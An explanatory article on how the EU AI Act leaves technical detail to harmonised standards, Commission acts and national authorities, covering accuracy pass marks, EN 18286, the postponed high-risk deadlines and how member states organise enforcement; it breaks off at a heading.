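# Delegated standard-setting for AI safety and consistency across national implementations

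## What does it mean for a law to leave the technical detail to others?

A framework law sets goals and general duties and leaves the technical detail to later acts or to other bodies. Legislators use framework laws for environmental protection, product safety and public health, and the European Union has used one for artificial intelligence since 2024. *Framework laws on the right to adequate food*, a 2019 brief by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) for African parliamentarians, defines a framework law as one that lays down general principles and obligations and lets the competent authorities define the measures within that frame. A framework law on food can therefore establish a right to adequate food without covering seeds or land tenure.

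The EU's AI Act leaves technical detail to others. It puts many of its duties on "high-risk" systems, such as AI for education, law enforcement or medical devices, and states them in words like "appropriate" and "acceptable". Someone then has to produce a technical specification, meaning the precise number, test or procedure that determines whether a company has met the duty. An implementer is anyone who supplies or applies that detail.

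### From a goal to a pass mark

Article 15 of the Act is a useful example because its wording is so far from anything testable. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy", but the text sets no number. The Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, and the provider (the company that develops the system and puts it on the market) must declare the accuracy level and the metrics in the instructions for use.

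Even the word "accuracy" is ambiguous. Machine-learning researchers use it for the share of correct answers, but Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) show in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* that in the Act it refers more broadly to how well a system performs its intended task.

The next level of detail comes from a harmonised standard, a European standard that the Commission has requested to support an EU law. The draft on accuracy, prEN 18229-2, should cover how to select, measure and validate metrics and what to document. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it not to set a pass mark, since European standards bodies tend to avoid hard value judgements and scientists have not agreed on acceptable error rates across such different uses. That leaves the pass mark to the provider, who must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" under Article 9(8).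 The provider chooses the metrics, decides how to weigh them, assembles the test set and sets the threshold.

Each of those choices can make a bad system look good. In 2025 the Associated Press reported on a skin-cancer app whose makers claimed 99.8% accuracy. But melanoma is rare, and if two people in a thousand have it, a program that always answers "no melanoma" is also 99.8% accurate while missing every case. The app may be far better than that, but the accuracy figure can't show whether it is.

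Recall is the share of real melanomas that a system finds, so the program that always answers "no" scores zero. But a provider that reported only recall could score 100% by flagging every mole. The provider therefore also needs precision, the share of flagged moles that really are melanoma, and must decide how many needless referrals to accept to avoid one missed cancer. Statistics cannot settle that question, although the answer ends up in a formula.

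Developers try to keep the proportions of sex, age, ethnicity and diagnosis right in their test data, but balancing all four at once requires a very large dataset. The usual compromises can hide poor results for smaller groups such as Black women.

*Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2025) proposes a general floor for the pass mark. The system should match average human accuracy on the task, or the accuracy of a non-AI system if a better one is in common use. Schnurr wrote the paper for the think tank CERRE, with support from Amazon and Microsoft among other members. The floor could be applied in practice, but the proposal doesn't specify which humans to count. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues compare an app that replaces a dermatologist's yearly check-up, which should outperform dermatologists, with one that only supplements visits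 to a general practitioner, where a lower score may be enough.

The last step is an assessment, which most providers of high-risk systems carry out themselves. A melanoma app, as a medical device, would probably need to be assessed by a notified body, an organisation that a country authorises to assess products before they go on sale. Either way, the assessment starts from a metric, a test set and a threshold that the provider chose.

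### One system in three countries

Suppose an AI system sorts photographs of moles into "refer" and "do not refer". It gets 98% of clear photographs right and 80% of difficult ones. The law requires "appropriate accuracy", and countries A, B and C each decide what that means and build their own test set.

| Country | Pass mark | National test set | The system's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
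| A | 90% | half clear, half difficult | 89% | fails |
| B | 95% | nine in ten clear | 96.2% | passes |
| C | 99% | all clear | 98% | fails |

Country A has the lowest pass mark but rejects the system, while the country with the middle pass mark accepts it. Ranking the three countries by pass mark would therefore wrongly suggest that A is the most lenient on difficult photographs.

A rival system scores 99% on clear photographs but only 60% on difficult ones. It fails badly in A, with 79.5%, but passes in B with 95.1% and in C with 99%. The rival is therefore on sale in two countries, while the first system is on sale in only one, even though the rival is worse for patients with difficult moles.

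### Who supplies the detail

Implementers come in five kinds, and only some of them are governments.

- Member states. EU law has required new buildings to be "nearly zero-energy" since 2021 and leaves each country to define the term. D'Agostino, Maduta and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the progress of Nearly Zero Energy Buildings (NZEBs) implementation in Europe*, estimated national limits for new single-family houses at anywhere from 15 to 95 kilowatt-hours per square metre a year. For new offices the range was 20 to 220.
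- Private standards bodies. EU medical-device law sets only the essential requirements for a product. According to guidance from the MDCG, the EU's coordination group for medical devices, the technical solutions sit in harmonised standards.
- Agencies. The Robert Schuman Foundation's *The types of European legislative acts* gives the example of REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which established the European Chemicals Agency. The agency writes guidance that companies use when they assess the safety of a substance.
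- The executive, through secondary rules. Legislators can empower the Commission to complement a law without a new vote on the law itself. Its Delegated Regulation 244/2012 laid down the method by which countries calculate the most cost-effective level of energy performance for buildings.
- The regulated companies. Manufacturers need not follow a harmonised standard; the European Commission's *Harmonised standards* page confirms that they may choose another technical solution. A lift maker who does so in effect writes the specification for its own lifts, and must then show that it meets the law.

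Under that last arrangement, a company has an incentive to write a definition that lets it pass more easily or pay less. Governments have a similar incentive, since a loose energy limit saves their own builders money.

### Regulations, directives and harmonisation

EU legislators choose between two main forms of law. A regulation is binding in its entirety and applies directly in every member state, according to *European Union regulations*, a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law database. A directive binds countries to a result but lets them choose the form and methods, so each country must first transpose it, or turn it into national law. Another EUR-Lex summary, *European Union directives*, gives the usual deadline as two years and uses the working-time directive as an example. That directive sets rest periods and a limit on weekly hours, and each country writes its own law to apply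 them.

EU laws also differ in whether countries may go further than the EU text. Under minimum harmonisation they may, so a country can give workers five weeks of paid leave where the directive guarantees four. Under full harmonisation, also called maximum harmonisation, a country's rules may be neither laxer nor stricter than the EU's.

The AI Act is a regulation that mostly works by full harmonisation. According to its first recital, member states may not restrict AI systems unless the Act explicitly authorises it. *Legal Imaginations of the AI Act*, an article in the *Common Market Law Review*, treats this as the Act's main effect. On that reading, the Act leaves countries almost no room to make their own rules for AI systems but places substantive duties on only a fraction of those systems, so countries lose more power to regulate than the EU uses.

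The three-country problem can still arise under the AI Act. Three parliaments could not enact pass marks of 90, 95 and 99%, because full harmonisation limits who may add rules, but it does not make a vague rule precise. The word "appropriate" is equally vague in every member state, so three national authorities can read it differently when they inspect a product. Van den Brink and Passalacqua, two scholars of EU legislation, make the general point that the adoption of an EU law begins a balancing act between unity and diversity, and that later choices by the member states are part of it.

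### Why legislators delegate, and what they pay

The most obvious reason to leave technical detail to others is expertise. Few members of parliament could design a test for a melanoma detector, whereas the committee that drafts the European AI standards draws on over 1,000 experts, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). The drawback is that private bodies end up in charge of public rules. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) describes how standards bodies fund themselves by charging for copies of texts that have in effect become part of EU law, a practice that has led to court cases. The same paper reports that a perceived lack of democratic legitimacy has confined questions of ethics and fundamental rights to non-binding technical reports.

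Delegation also saves time. Legislators can pass a general duty while engineers still argue about the tests, and can later let others update the detail without reopening the law. Legislators can instead write the number themselves, as Article 51(2) of the AI Act does for the most capable general-purpose models (models able to do many different tasks, such as large language models), with a threshold of 10^25 operations of training computation. Such a figure can be applied immediately, but it becomes outdated as the technology changes.

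Delegating the technical detail lets a law pass sooner, but everyone then has to wait for that detail. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* found that the standards and guidelines needed for consistent application were progressing slowly, and in July 2026 an amending regulation postponed the high-risk duties (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The accuracy duty now applies from 2 December 2027 to the Act's list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to products such as medical devices (Future of Life Institute, *Article 15*). *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) warns that without finished standards, every provider has to devise its own proof of adequacy and assessors can hardly compare cases.

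Local conditions provide a third motive. The European Union's *Marine Strategy Framework Directive* (2008) justifies national definitions of a healthy sea by the diverse conditions and needs of Europe's marine regions. This is a good argument, because seas such as the Baltic and the Mediterranean differ. But legislators lose the ability to tell whether a country's standard differs because of local conditions or because it is lax. Some of the spread in the building limits surely reflects climate, but countries also measure different things. D'Agostino and colleagues counted 20 countries or regions with a limit on total primary energy, 13 with one on non-renewable energy and 12 with an energy class, with a good deal of overlap. They had to convert the limits before they could compare them.

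The US Clean Water Act leaves a great deal of technical detail to the states. It aims to restore the "biological integrity" of the nation's waters but does not define the phrase. According to *Intercalibration of aquatic ecological assessment methods in the European Union* (Poikane, Zampoukas and colleagues, 2014), the states choose their own methods and boundaries, and a state that sets no numerical criteria faces no penalty.

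Finally, a vague adjective lets people who disagree vote for the same text. The disagreement then moves to a place where fewer people are watching. Whether a river is clean enough is partly a political question, yet Poikane and colleagues found that most national boundaries in the EU came from expert judgement and from cutting the scale into equal steps, which have no particular connection with what a river needs. For AI accuracy, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues attribute the open wording to the range of uses and not to a political quarrel, but the provider still has to weigh missed cancers against false alarms.

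### Adequacy and consistency

Recital 3 of the AI Act, as reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 3* page, calls for a "consistent and high level of protection". This combines two aims, consistency and adequacy. Consistency means that the same rule requires the same thing in different places, while adequacy means that a definition is strict and specific enough to achieve the law's goal.

Countries can make their rules consistent without making them safe, and the reverse. Suppose that A, B and C all adopt B's rule, which requires a score of 95% on B's mostly easy test set. Their rules are now consistent, but the system that gets 40% of difficult moles wrong passes in all three countries. If they instead adopted three different definitions, each strict enough to protect patients, the only burden would fall on the company, which would have to run three tests.

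In water law, the EU compares national methods for judging rivers and lakes through intercalibration, which places them on one scale and corrects the outliers. Yet Poikane and colleagues report that almost a third of some 300 methods in an earlier review had failed to show a significant relationship with human pressures on the water. Two countries' methods can agree about a river even if neither responds to the pollution in it.

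Reviewers can check whether definitions are adequate and whether they are consistent in four main ways. In a document review, an outside body reads the implementers' written definitions and judges them against the law's goal. A common scale converts different definitions into the same unit, so a reviewer can see which is stricter. With a shared test case, every implementer assesses the same system or file, and the reviewer compares the verdicts. In checked reporting, implementers report their results and the reviewer tests them against independent evidence.

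## Who writes the technical detail of the EU's AI Act?

For high-risk AI systems, a joint committee of two private standards bodies writes most of the technical detail. CEN, the European Committee for Standardisation, and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical engineering, set up the committee, Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), in June 2021. The European Commission orders the standards, follows the drafting and decides whether the finished text gets legal force, but its officials do not write it.

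The duties that need detail are in Articles 8 to 17 of the AI Act. Articles 9 to 15 cover the system itself, including risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 requires the company to run a quality management system, a documented set of internal procedures for keeping its products within the law. Most of the wording is open-ended. For example, the Act requires "appropriate" accuracy, data that are "sufficiently representative" (Article 10) and a system that people can "effectively" oversee (Article 14).

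### From a request to a legal presumption

The Commission starts the process with a standardisation request. It sent the first one for AI in 2023, before the legislators had adopted the Act, and replaced it with an amended version in 2025. The Commission's FAQ on AI standards lists ten requested areas: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (the procedure for showing that a system complies). CEN and CENELEC must report on progress every six months and must describe how they have involved small firms and civil society.

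JTC 21 then drafts the standards. Experts apply through their national standards body, such as AFNOR in France, and join one of five working groups, on strategy, operations, engineering, societal aspects and cybersecurity. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the committee's November plenary in Copenhagen, according to the December 2025 edition of the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*. Seven Commission officials are registered as non-voting observers.

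When a working group finishes a draft, the national bodies open it to public enquiry. Anyone in a member country may comment, including people who do not belong to the national body. The members of CEN and CENELEC then hold a formal vote, and the two organisations publish the standard.

At that point the standard has no special standing in EU law, and the Commission has to assess it. The Commission can hire outside consultants for this, but for the AI Act it relies on staff from its AI Office and its in-house research service. They use a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC, under which tests should be reproducible and the text should not leave room for arbitrary choices or interpret the legal requirements.

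When the legal requirement is a word like "appropriate", it is hard to write a standard without either interpreting the law or choosing arbitrarily. A standard that set a minimum accuracy for melanoma detectors would be interpreting Article 15. If the accuracy standard sets no such minimum, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect, the Commission will have to decide whether it is still specific enough to cite.

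If the assessment is favourable, the Commission adopts an implementing decision that cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The law then presumes that anyone who follows the standard meets the duties it covers. The Commission describes this presumption of conformity as a shift in the burden of proof. An inspector who doubts a melanoma detector would have to show that it breaks the law, whereas without the presumption the provider would have to show that it complies. A mandatory annex, Annex Z, links the standard's clauses to the law's articles, so the presumption doesn't extend to other duties.

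Citation can also spare a company an outside assessment. Under Article 43, providers of most biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may assess their own systems if they apply harmonised standards in full. Otherwise, a notified body must do the assessment.

Member states and the European Parliament can formally object to a cited standard, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

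### EN 18286, the first finished standard

Only one AI standard is known to have completed the route. JTC 21's operations group drafted EN 18286:2026, on quality management, and CEN sent the draft to enquiry on 30 October 2025, according to iTeh's *prEN 18286*, an entry in a standards catalogue. The enquiry closed on 22 January 2026. The formal vote closed on 11 June, according to a later entry, iTeh's *EN 18286* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, dates the adoption to 12 July. Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 then cited the standard with effect from 14 October 2026, 349 days after the enquiry began.

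The standard specifies how providers of AI systems in any sector should define, implement, maintain and improve their quality management systems. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, explains that the presumption of conformity that comes with the standard applies to Article 17.

Article 17 has thirteen headings, including a strategy for complying with the Act, design control, testing before, during and after development, data management, monitoring after sale, incident reporting, record-keeping, and which managers are accountable for what. The provider must also write down which technical specifications it applies and, where harmonised standards do not cover a requirement, how it will meet that requirement.

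The Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for AI management, and rejected it for Article 17 because its purpose and its notion of risk differ from the Act's, although adopting it would have been quicker. ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, so a company may count a lost contract as a risk. The Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, and is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

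The presumption of conformity that comes with EN 18286 covers a company's procedures, not the quality of its product, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* overstates the effect when it says the new standard "changes everything". The provider of the detector from the previous section, which gets 40% of difficult moles wrong, could have a written test plan, a manager who signs off the results and a complete archive, and could benefit from the presumption for Article 17 while selling that detector. The quality system would record the provider's pass mark without assessing it, and whether the detector's accuracy is "appropriate" would remain a question under Article 15.

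EN 18286 also fits the Commission's own checklist awkwardly. Under one criterion, requirements should cover a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. A quality management standard can hardly meet that criterion, because Article 17 places a duty on the company.

### Where the other standards stand

In December 2025 ETUC reported the stage that each draft had reached.

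| Subject | Article | Stage in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | Group reviewing over 400 requests to reconsider parts of the text |
| Datasets; bias | 10 | Working drafts due in late 2025 or early 2026 |
| Logging, transparency, human oversight (prEN 18229-1) | 12–14 | Enquiry expected from 23 January 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness (prEN 18229-2) | 15 | Enquiry expected from 11 February 2026 |
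| Cybersecurity | 15 | Complete redraft after a Commission review |
| Quality management (EN 18286) | 17 | In enquiry; cited in October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | Enquiry planned by February 2026 |

CEN and CENELEC had promised the key standards by the last quarter of 2026. On 2 December 2026, the law firm Arthur Cox was still describing EN 18286 as the first to reach the Official Journal.

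As a rough guide, if the accuracy draft entered enquiry on the planned date and took the same 349 days as EN 18286 to go from enquiry to citation, the Commission would cite it in late January 2027. At that pace, a draft that enters enquiry after mid-December 2026 would not be cited by 2 December 2027, when the first high-risk duties start to apply. Even a draft cited just before then would leave companies no time to adapt. EN 18286 was probably one of the easier standards to write, because quality management is an old discipline and the standard did not require a new way to measure bias.

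### What the Commission can write itself

Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission adopt its own technical specifications, called common specifications, as a substitute for harmonised standards. It may do so if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline, or produce standards that depart from the request or do not adequately address fundamental rights. There must also be no suitable standard cited in the Official Journal and none expected within a reasonable time. Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, but they are less optional, because a company that departs from them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, it must repeal the overlapping specification.

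The Commission has not adopted common specifications, although the delay to the standards seems to have given it grounds to do so. When the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked about this in 2025, the Commission replied that it was not planning common specifications "at this stage". It said it valued a process that reflects the state of the art and a consensus of industry and society, and that any alternative would also have to be ready before the duties applied. It would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

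There is also a practical reason, which the Commission did not give. Its officials have blamed JTC 21's delays largely on a shortage of technical experts, and the Commission would need many of the same experts to write its own specifications.

The Commission has turned to guidelines instead. These do not bind companies or courts and carry no presumption of conformity, but they can settle many questions in practice. For example, the May 2026 draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk cover AI that adjusts combustion in a household gas appliance, even if the maker describes its purpose as saving energy, because a failure could cause a fire or carbon monoxide poisoning, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that the Commission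 is also drafting guidelines in case the standards are not ready for the 2027 deadline. The Commission has also endorsed a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models.

The Commission has firmer powers when it adopts delegated or implementing acts. Delegated acts can change parts of the AI Act itself, for example by adding uses to the high-risk list or adjusting the computation threshold for the most capable general-purpose models. Implementing acts set uniform conditions for applying the law. They include common specifications and the decision that cited EN 18286.

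### Late standards and new deadlines

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2027 to products. By autumn 2025 it was clear that the standards would miss the first date. Adam Leon Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* reports that this surprised few of the people involved.

The shortage of experts that the Commission cites is only one cause. Smith also points to the size of JTC 21, which is one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory and has to reach consensus. The Commission has also asked for standards in areas where no established practice exists. This last problem seems the hardest to fix, because recruiting more people would not let the committee standardise a method that nobody has yet worked out.

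CEN and CENELEC reacted in two steps. On 30 September 2025, their technical boards froze new projects that had no direct link to the Commission's request, according to the November edition of ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). In mid-October, they decided that a small group of already active experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and that a draft could skip the formal vote if it won a positive vote at the enquiry stage.

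CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as exceptional and temporary, and stresses that each draft still goes to its working group for comment and then to public enquiry. But where the boards skip the formal vote, JTC 21 will deal with the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard. If a patients' group points out during the enquiry that a test method hides poor results on dark skin, the method could still appear in the first version. If the Commission cites that version, providers can rely on it until a new one replaces it.

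The Commission has tried to catch problems earlier. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found faults in their scope, how they fitted together and how detailed their requirements were. The Commission has since promised to assess every requested standard before its public enquiry. EN 18286 did go through a formal vote.

The other response was to move the deadlines. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to tie the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other support. Once the Commission decided that enough support was available, the duties would have applied six months later to the listed uses and twelve months later to products. The proposal also set outer limits of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively, after which the duties would apply regardless.

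Parliament and the Council dropped the trigger, a Commission declaration that support was sufficient, and kept the outer limits as fixed dates. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect in July 2026, delays the duties by sixteen months for listed uses and twelve for products. The duties therefore cannot start earlier than they would have under the proposal. If the Commission had made its declaration in March 2027, the proposal would have started the duties for listed uses in September, three months before the fixed date.

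In exchange, the legislators got certainty and removed an incentive to delay. Under the proposal, companies with experts on JTC 21 could have gained time by drafting slowly. With a fixed date, drafting slowly would only leave them without the standard when the rules apply. But the rules will apply on that date even if the standards aren't ready, so the Commission needs its fallback guidelines.

The postponement also exempts more systems from the high-risk rules. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that, under the amended Act, these rules apply to systems already in service before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A recruitment tool that goes on sale in the autumn of 2027 can therefore stay outside the rules as long as its maker does not change the design significantly. The position of public authorities is less clear.

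### How much may the legislators hand over?

The EU treaties limit delegation to the Commission. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), a law may let the Commission supplement or amend its "non-essential elements" by delegated act. The law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of that power, and the legislators must settle the essential elements themselves. They can reserve the right to revoke the power or block a particular act. Under Article 291, representatives of the member states supervise the Commission when it adopts implementing acts.

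Neither article mentions private standards bodies, so lawyers usually turn to the 1958 *Meroni* judgment. The authority that ran the European Coal and Steel Community had let private bodies manage a fund for scrap metal, and an Italian steel company challenged a levy. The Court of Justice held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers whose use it can check against objective criteria, but not discretion so wide that the recipient in effect makes policy.

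The Court has since shown some flexibility. In 2014 it upheld the EU securities regulator's power to restrict short selling in emergencies, because the legislators had limited that power with criteria and conditions.

JTC 21 probably does not exercise the kind of discretion that *Meroni* forbids when it writes EN 18286, because setting a procedure for keeping records is an almost purely executive task. A standard that set an acceptable number of missed cancers would look much more like policy. The usual defence is that no delegation takes place, because companies can ignore a harmonised standard and the Commission decides whether to cite it. The first reason is weak in practice, because small providers may not be able to afford their own proof of compliance. The second depends on how closely the Commission reviews the standard before citing it.

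In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court of Justice ruled that it can interpret a cited harmonised standard because such a standard is part of EU law. A builder in Ireland had sued a supplier over stone filling that damaged a youth centre in Dublin. Their contract relied on a harmonised standard, and the Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret it. The Court of Justice based its ruling partly on the Commission's control over the process, because the Commission requests the standard, subjects the work to "detailed monitoring" and decides on publication.

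After the ruling, the Commission revised its template for requests, wrote guidance for the officials who check standards, and moved the citations to the part of the Official Journal that contains legislation. It still maintains that it may not interfere in a standard's technical content, provided the drafters follow the proper procedure and the text matches the law. This division between technical and legal questions may be workable for lift cables, but it is blurred for AI, because the choice of a bias measure is a technical decision that also determines how much protection people get.

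In *Public.Resource.Org*, decided in March 2024, two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for harmonised standards on toys and nickel, which standards bodies sell. The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure, since people must be able to read the law that applies to them. The Commission accepts that it must disclose cited standards, which now include EN 18286. It argues that drafts, minutes and agendas are different, because a text has no legal effect before citation, and that it must withhold them to protect the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. On that reading, the public has a right to read a standard only after its content has been decided.

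### The dispute over private committees

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman. It argued that if harmonised standards are part of EU law, the people who write them should work in the open. The group wanted the Commission to publish JTC 21's minutes and its experts' affiliations, require consultants to name their clients, and balance the interests on the committee, which it described as dominated by a few large companies.

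The European Commission answered that translating law into technical specifications takes industry expertise, and that the companies that will use the standards can reasonably expect to take part. This is a fair point. It also cited a 2025 JTC 21 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The survey is weaker evidence than it looks, because outsiders cannot access the platform that holds its results, a headcount does not show who drafts the standards, and a consultant whose client is a large technology company could presumably tick "independent". The Commission said it held no official figures, which also makes the complainant's claim of dominance hard to verify.

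The Commission also refused to extend the rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, a requirement that would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. But that objection applies to only one of the group's demands, since JTC 21 could publish a list of its experts' affiliations without excluding anyone.

Civil society has a place in the process. The EU pays four organisations representing small firms, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions a total of about €4.2 million a year for all their work on standards, not only on AI. The small-business organisation chairs the working group that drafted EN 18286. The consumer organisation, ANEC, has experts in every working group, while the environmental one mostly follows the work from a distance. *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, by the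 EESC, the EU's advisory body for employers, workers and civil society, recommends better funding for such groups and an advance check of each standardisation request.

Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026) reports that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and meaningfully reviewed the substance of standards before approving them. Anjinho nevertheless suggested ways to increase transparency and encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies on it. Her finding does not settle whether private committees should write the standards at all, which is a question for legislators.

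The committees also often seem to avoid deciding questions of rights, contrary to the assumption behind the complaint. For example, ETUC reported in December 2025 that the draft on bias would cover, among other things, "bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". If a recruitment tool ranked women lower than equally qualified men, EU equality law would apply regardless of the standard. But under that wording, whether the ranking counted as unwanted bias would depend at least partly on what the tool's maker and the employer had specified. The committee would be leaving the decision to the companies with the most to gain from a loose definition, and publishing its minutes would not change that.

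Article 41 allows the Commission to adopt common specifications where standards do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. So far the Commission has not used this power.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed reforming the whole standards system. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* reports that the reform would set clearer deadlines, clarify when common specifications can be used, and let other standards organisations contribute when the need is urgent. It would cut the average time to produce a standard from six years to four, strengthen the duty to include small firms, civil society and academics, and make standards developed under EU law free to read. Parliament and the Council still have to approve the reform, so JTC 21 will probably finish most of its first AI standards under the present rules.

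## Where can EU countries still apply the AI Act differently?

The AI Act applies directly in all 27 member states, but each government has to appoint the authorities that enforce it, set penalties and set up a sandbox, a supervised environment for testing AI systems. The Act outlines these tasks but leaves much of their design to each country.

Countries can organise enforcement differently, for example by giving fifteen regulators a job that another country gives to one. They can also demand different things of the same product, so that a melanoma app passes in one country and fails in another. The organisational differences are well documented, because researchers can count authorities and read national bills. There is little evidence about differences in what countries demand, because the high-risk duties start in December 2027 at the earliest and no inspector has yet had to decide whether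 a high-risk system's accuracy is "appropriate". In *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations*, Schrepel (2026) mapped national AI laws and bills since 2021, found that more than half apply the AI Act, and concluded that enforcement now tests the single market more than national rules do.

| Subject | What the Act fixes | What each country decides |
|---|---|---|
| Authorities | At least one of each required type | Which bodies, and how many |
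| Staff | "Adequate" resources and a list of expertise | Headcount and budget |
| Fines | Maximum amounts | The size of each fine, and whether public bodies pay |
| Sandboxes | Access to at least one | Its size, its focus and whether to share it |
| Live facial recognition by police | A ban with narrow exceptions | Whether police may use the exceptions |
| Notified bodies | Conditions of competence and independence | Which applicants to authorise |

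### How far countries have got

Every country needs a market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems already on sale, and a notifying authority, which authorises and monitors notified bodies. Each country must also name a single point of contact for the Commission and the other countries. The deadline for all three was 2 August 2025.

Most EU governments missed the deadline for naming their AI Act contact points. In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a note from the European Parliament's research service, Marcelin (2026) found eight contact points on the Commission's list in March 2026. Three of them, in Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, still awaited final adoption at national level, according to the Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* page.

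The list also omitted some countries that had acted. Denmark's law had been in force since August 2025 and Finland's since January 2026, and Hungary had appointed its authorities by government decree in 2025. In June 2026 the Future of Life Institute counted nine countries with both types of authority in place, twelve that had made partial progress and six that had appointed none.

A much larger number was circulating by the spring of 2026. The law firm CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* counts the regulators for 38 categories of product, such as toys, lifts and fertilisers, on the grounds that whoever checks a product must also check the AI inside it. The total includes the Hellenic Recycling Agency and a regional inspectorate in Madeira. CMS infers that the member states met their deadline, but this seems inconsistent with the Commission's own list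 of contact points. Most of these regulators existed long before the AI Act, so the total shows how many bodies might one day enforce part of it, not how many governments have organised themselves to do so. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) counts only bodies with a specific role under the Act and finds 72 in the 27 member states plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein.

The latest count dates from 9 November 2026. According to the Greek financial newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη* (2026), the Commission confirmed that Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had designated no authority and ten more countries had taken only a provisional decision. That leaves eleven with a final decision, fifteen months after the deadline. Hungary's place on the list conflicts with the decree that the Future of Life Institute recorded, and the reports do not explain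 the difference.

The Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and duties such as labelling deepfakes since August 2026, but someone in Vienna who suspects a local company of breaking a ban has no designated Austrian authority to complain to. Delays in setting up national authorities are also part of why the high-risk duties were postponed. A recital of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment that moved the dates, cites these delays alongside the late standards.

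The Commission can open an infringement procedure, which can lead to a case before the Court of Justice. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, has asked the Commission to open one.

### Ireland, Germany and Poland

Ireland designated 15 existing regulators as market surveillance authorities in September 2025, when few other countries were ready, as Euronews (2025) reported. The minister for enterprise is the single point of contact, and the government planned a National AI Office, due by August 2026, to take over that role and coordinate the regulators. Under this arrangement, regulators oversee AI in products they already know. The Health Products Regulatory Authority, for example, already oversees medical devices and is one of Ireland's four notifying authorities. But the 15 regulators may interpret the word "appropriate" differently, and the coordinating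 office has to notice when they do.

Germany's federal cabinet adopted a bill in February 2026 that would make the Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates telecoms, energy, post and railways, the lead agency for the AI Act, serving as both market surveillance authority and notifying authority. In June the bill still had to pass both chambers of parliament.

Germany and Ireland differ less than they appear to, because CMS notes that many other German authorities would keep a role. In either country, a medical-device regulator would probably check a melanoma app. The difference matters more for a recruitment tool or a system that marks exams, since no product regulator has inspected these systems before. In Germany, most of these cases would go to one agency, which could compare them, while Ireland has to assign each to one of its fifteen regulators.

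Poland's bill creates a new institution, the Commission on Development and Safety of AI, as the sole market surveillance authority. The lower house adopted the bill in June 2026 and sent it to the upper house. According to the Blavatnik School of Government's *The AI Act's enforcement gap*, no other EU country is building a new institution for this purpose, while France plans to involve 14 separate bodies. A new body can hire AI specialists from the start, but it has no inspectors with years of experience in hospitals or factories.

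Cabas Arráiz classified 67% of the 30 countries as federated, meaning that several regulators share the work, and 26.7% as centralised. These labels are rough, since the Netherlands counts as centralised even though its draft law names ten authorities.

Countries have also chosen agencies with very different backgrounds to enforce the Act. In a survey of 19 countries, Cullen International (2026) found that nine had given enforcement powers to their telecoms regulators. Italy picked its cybersecurity agency, while Luxembourg's draft law names the data protection commission. A cybersecurity agency may look first at whether an attacker can manipulate a recruitment tool, while a data protection commission may look first at how the tool handles applicants' personal details. These differences could plausibly lead countries to apply the Act differently, but nobody has yet measured the effect.

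### Staff and fines

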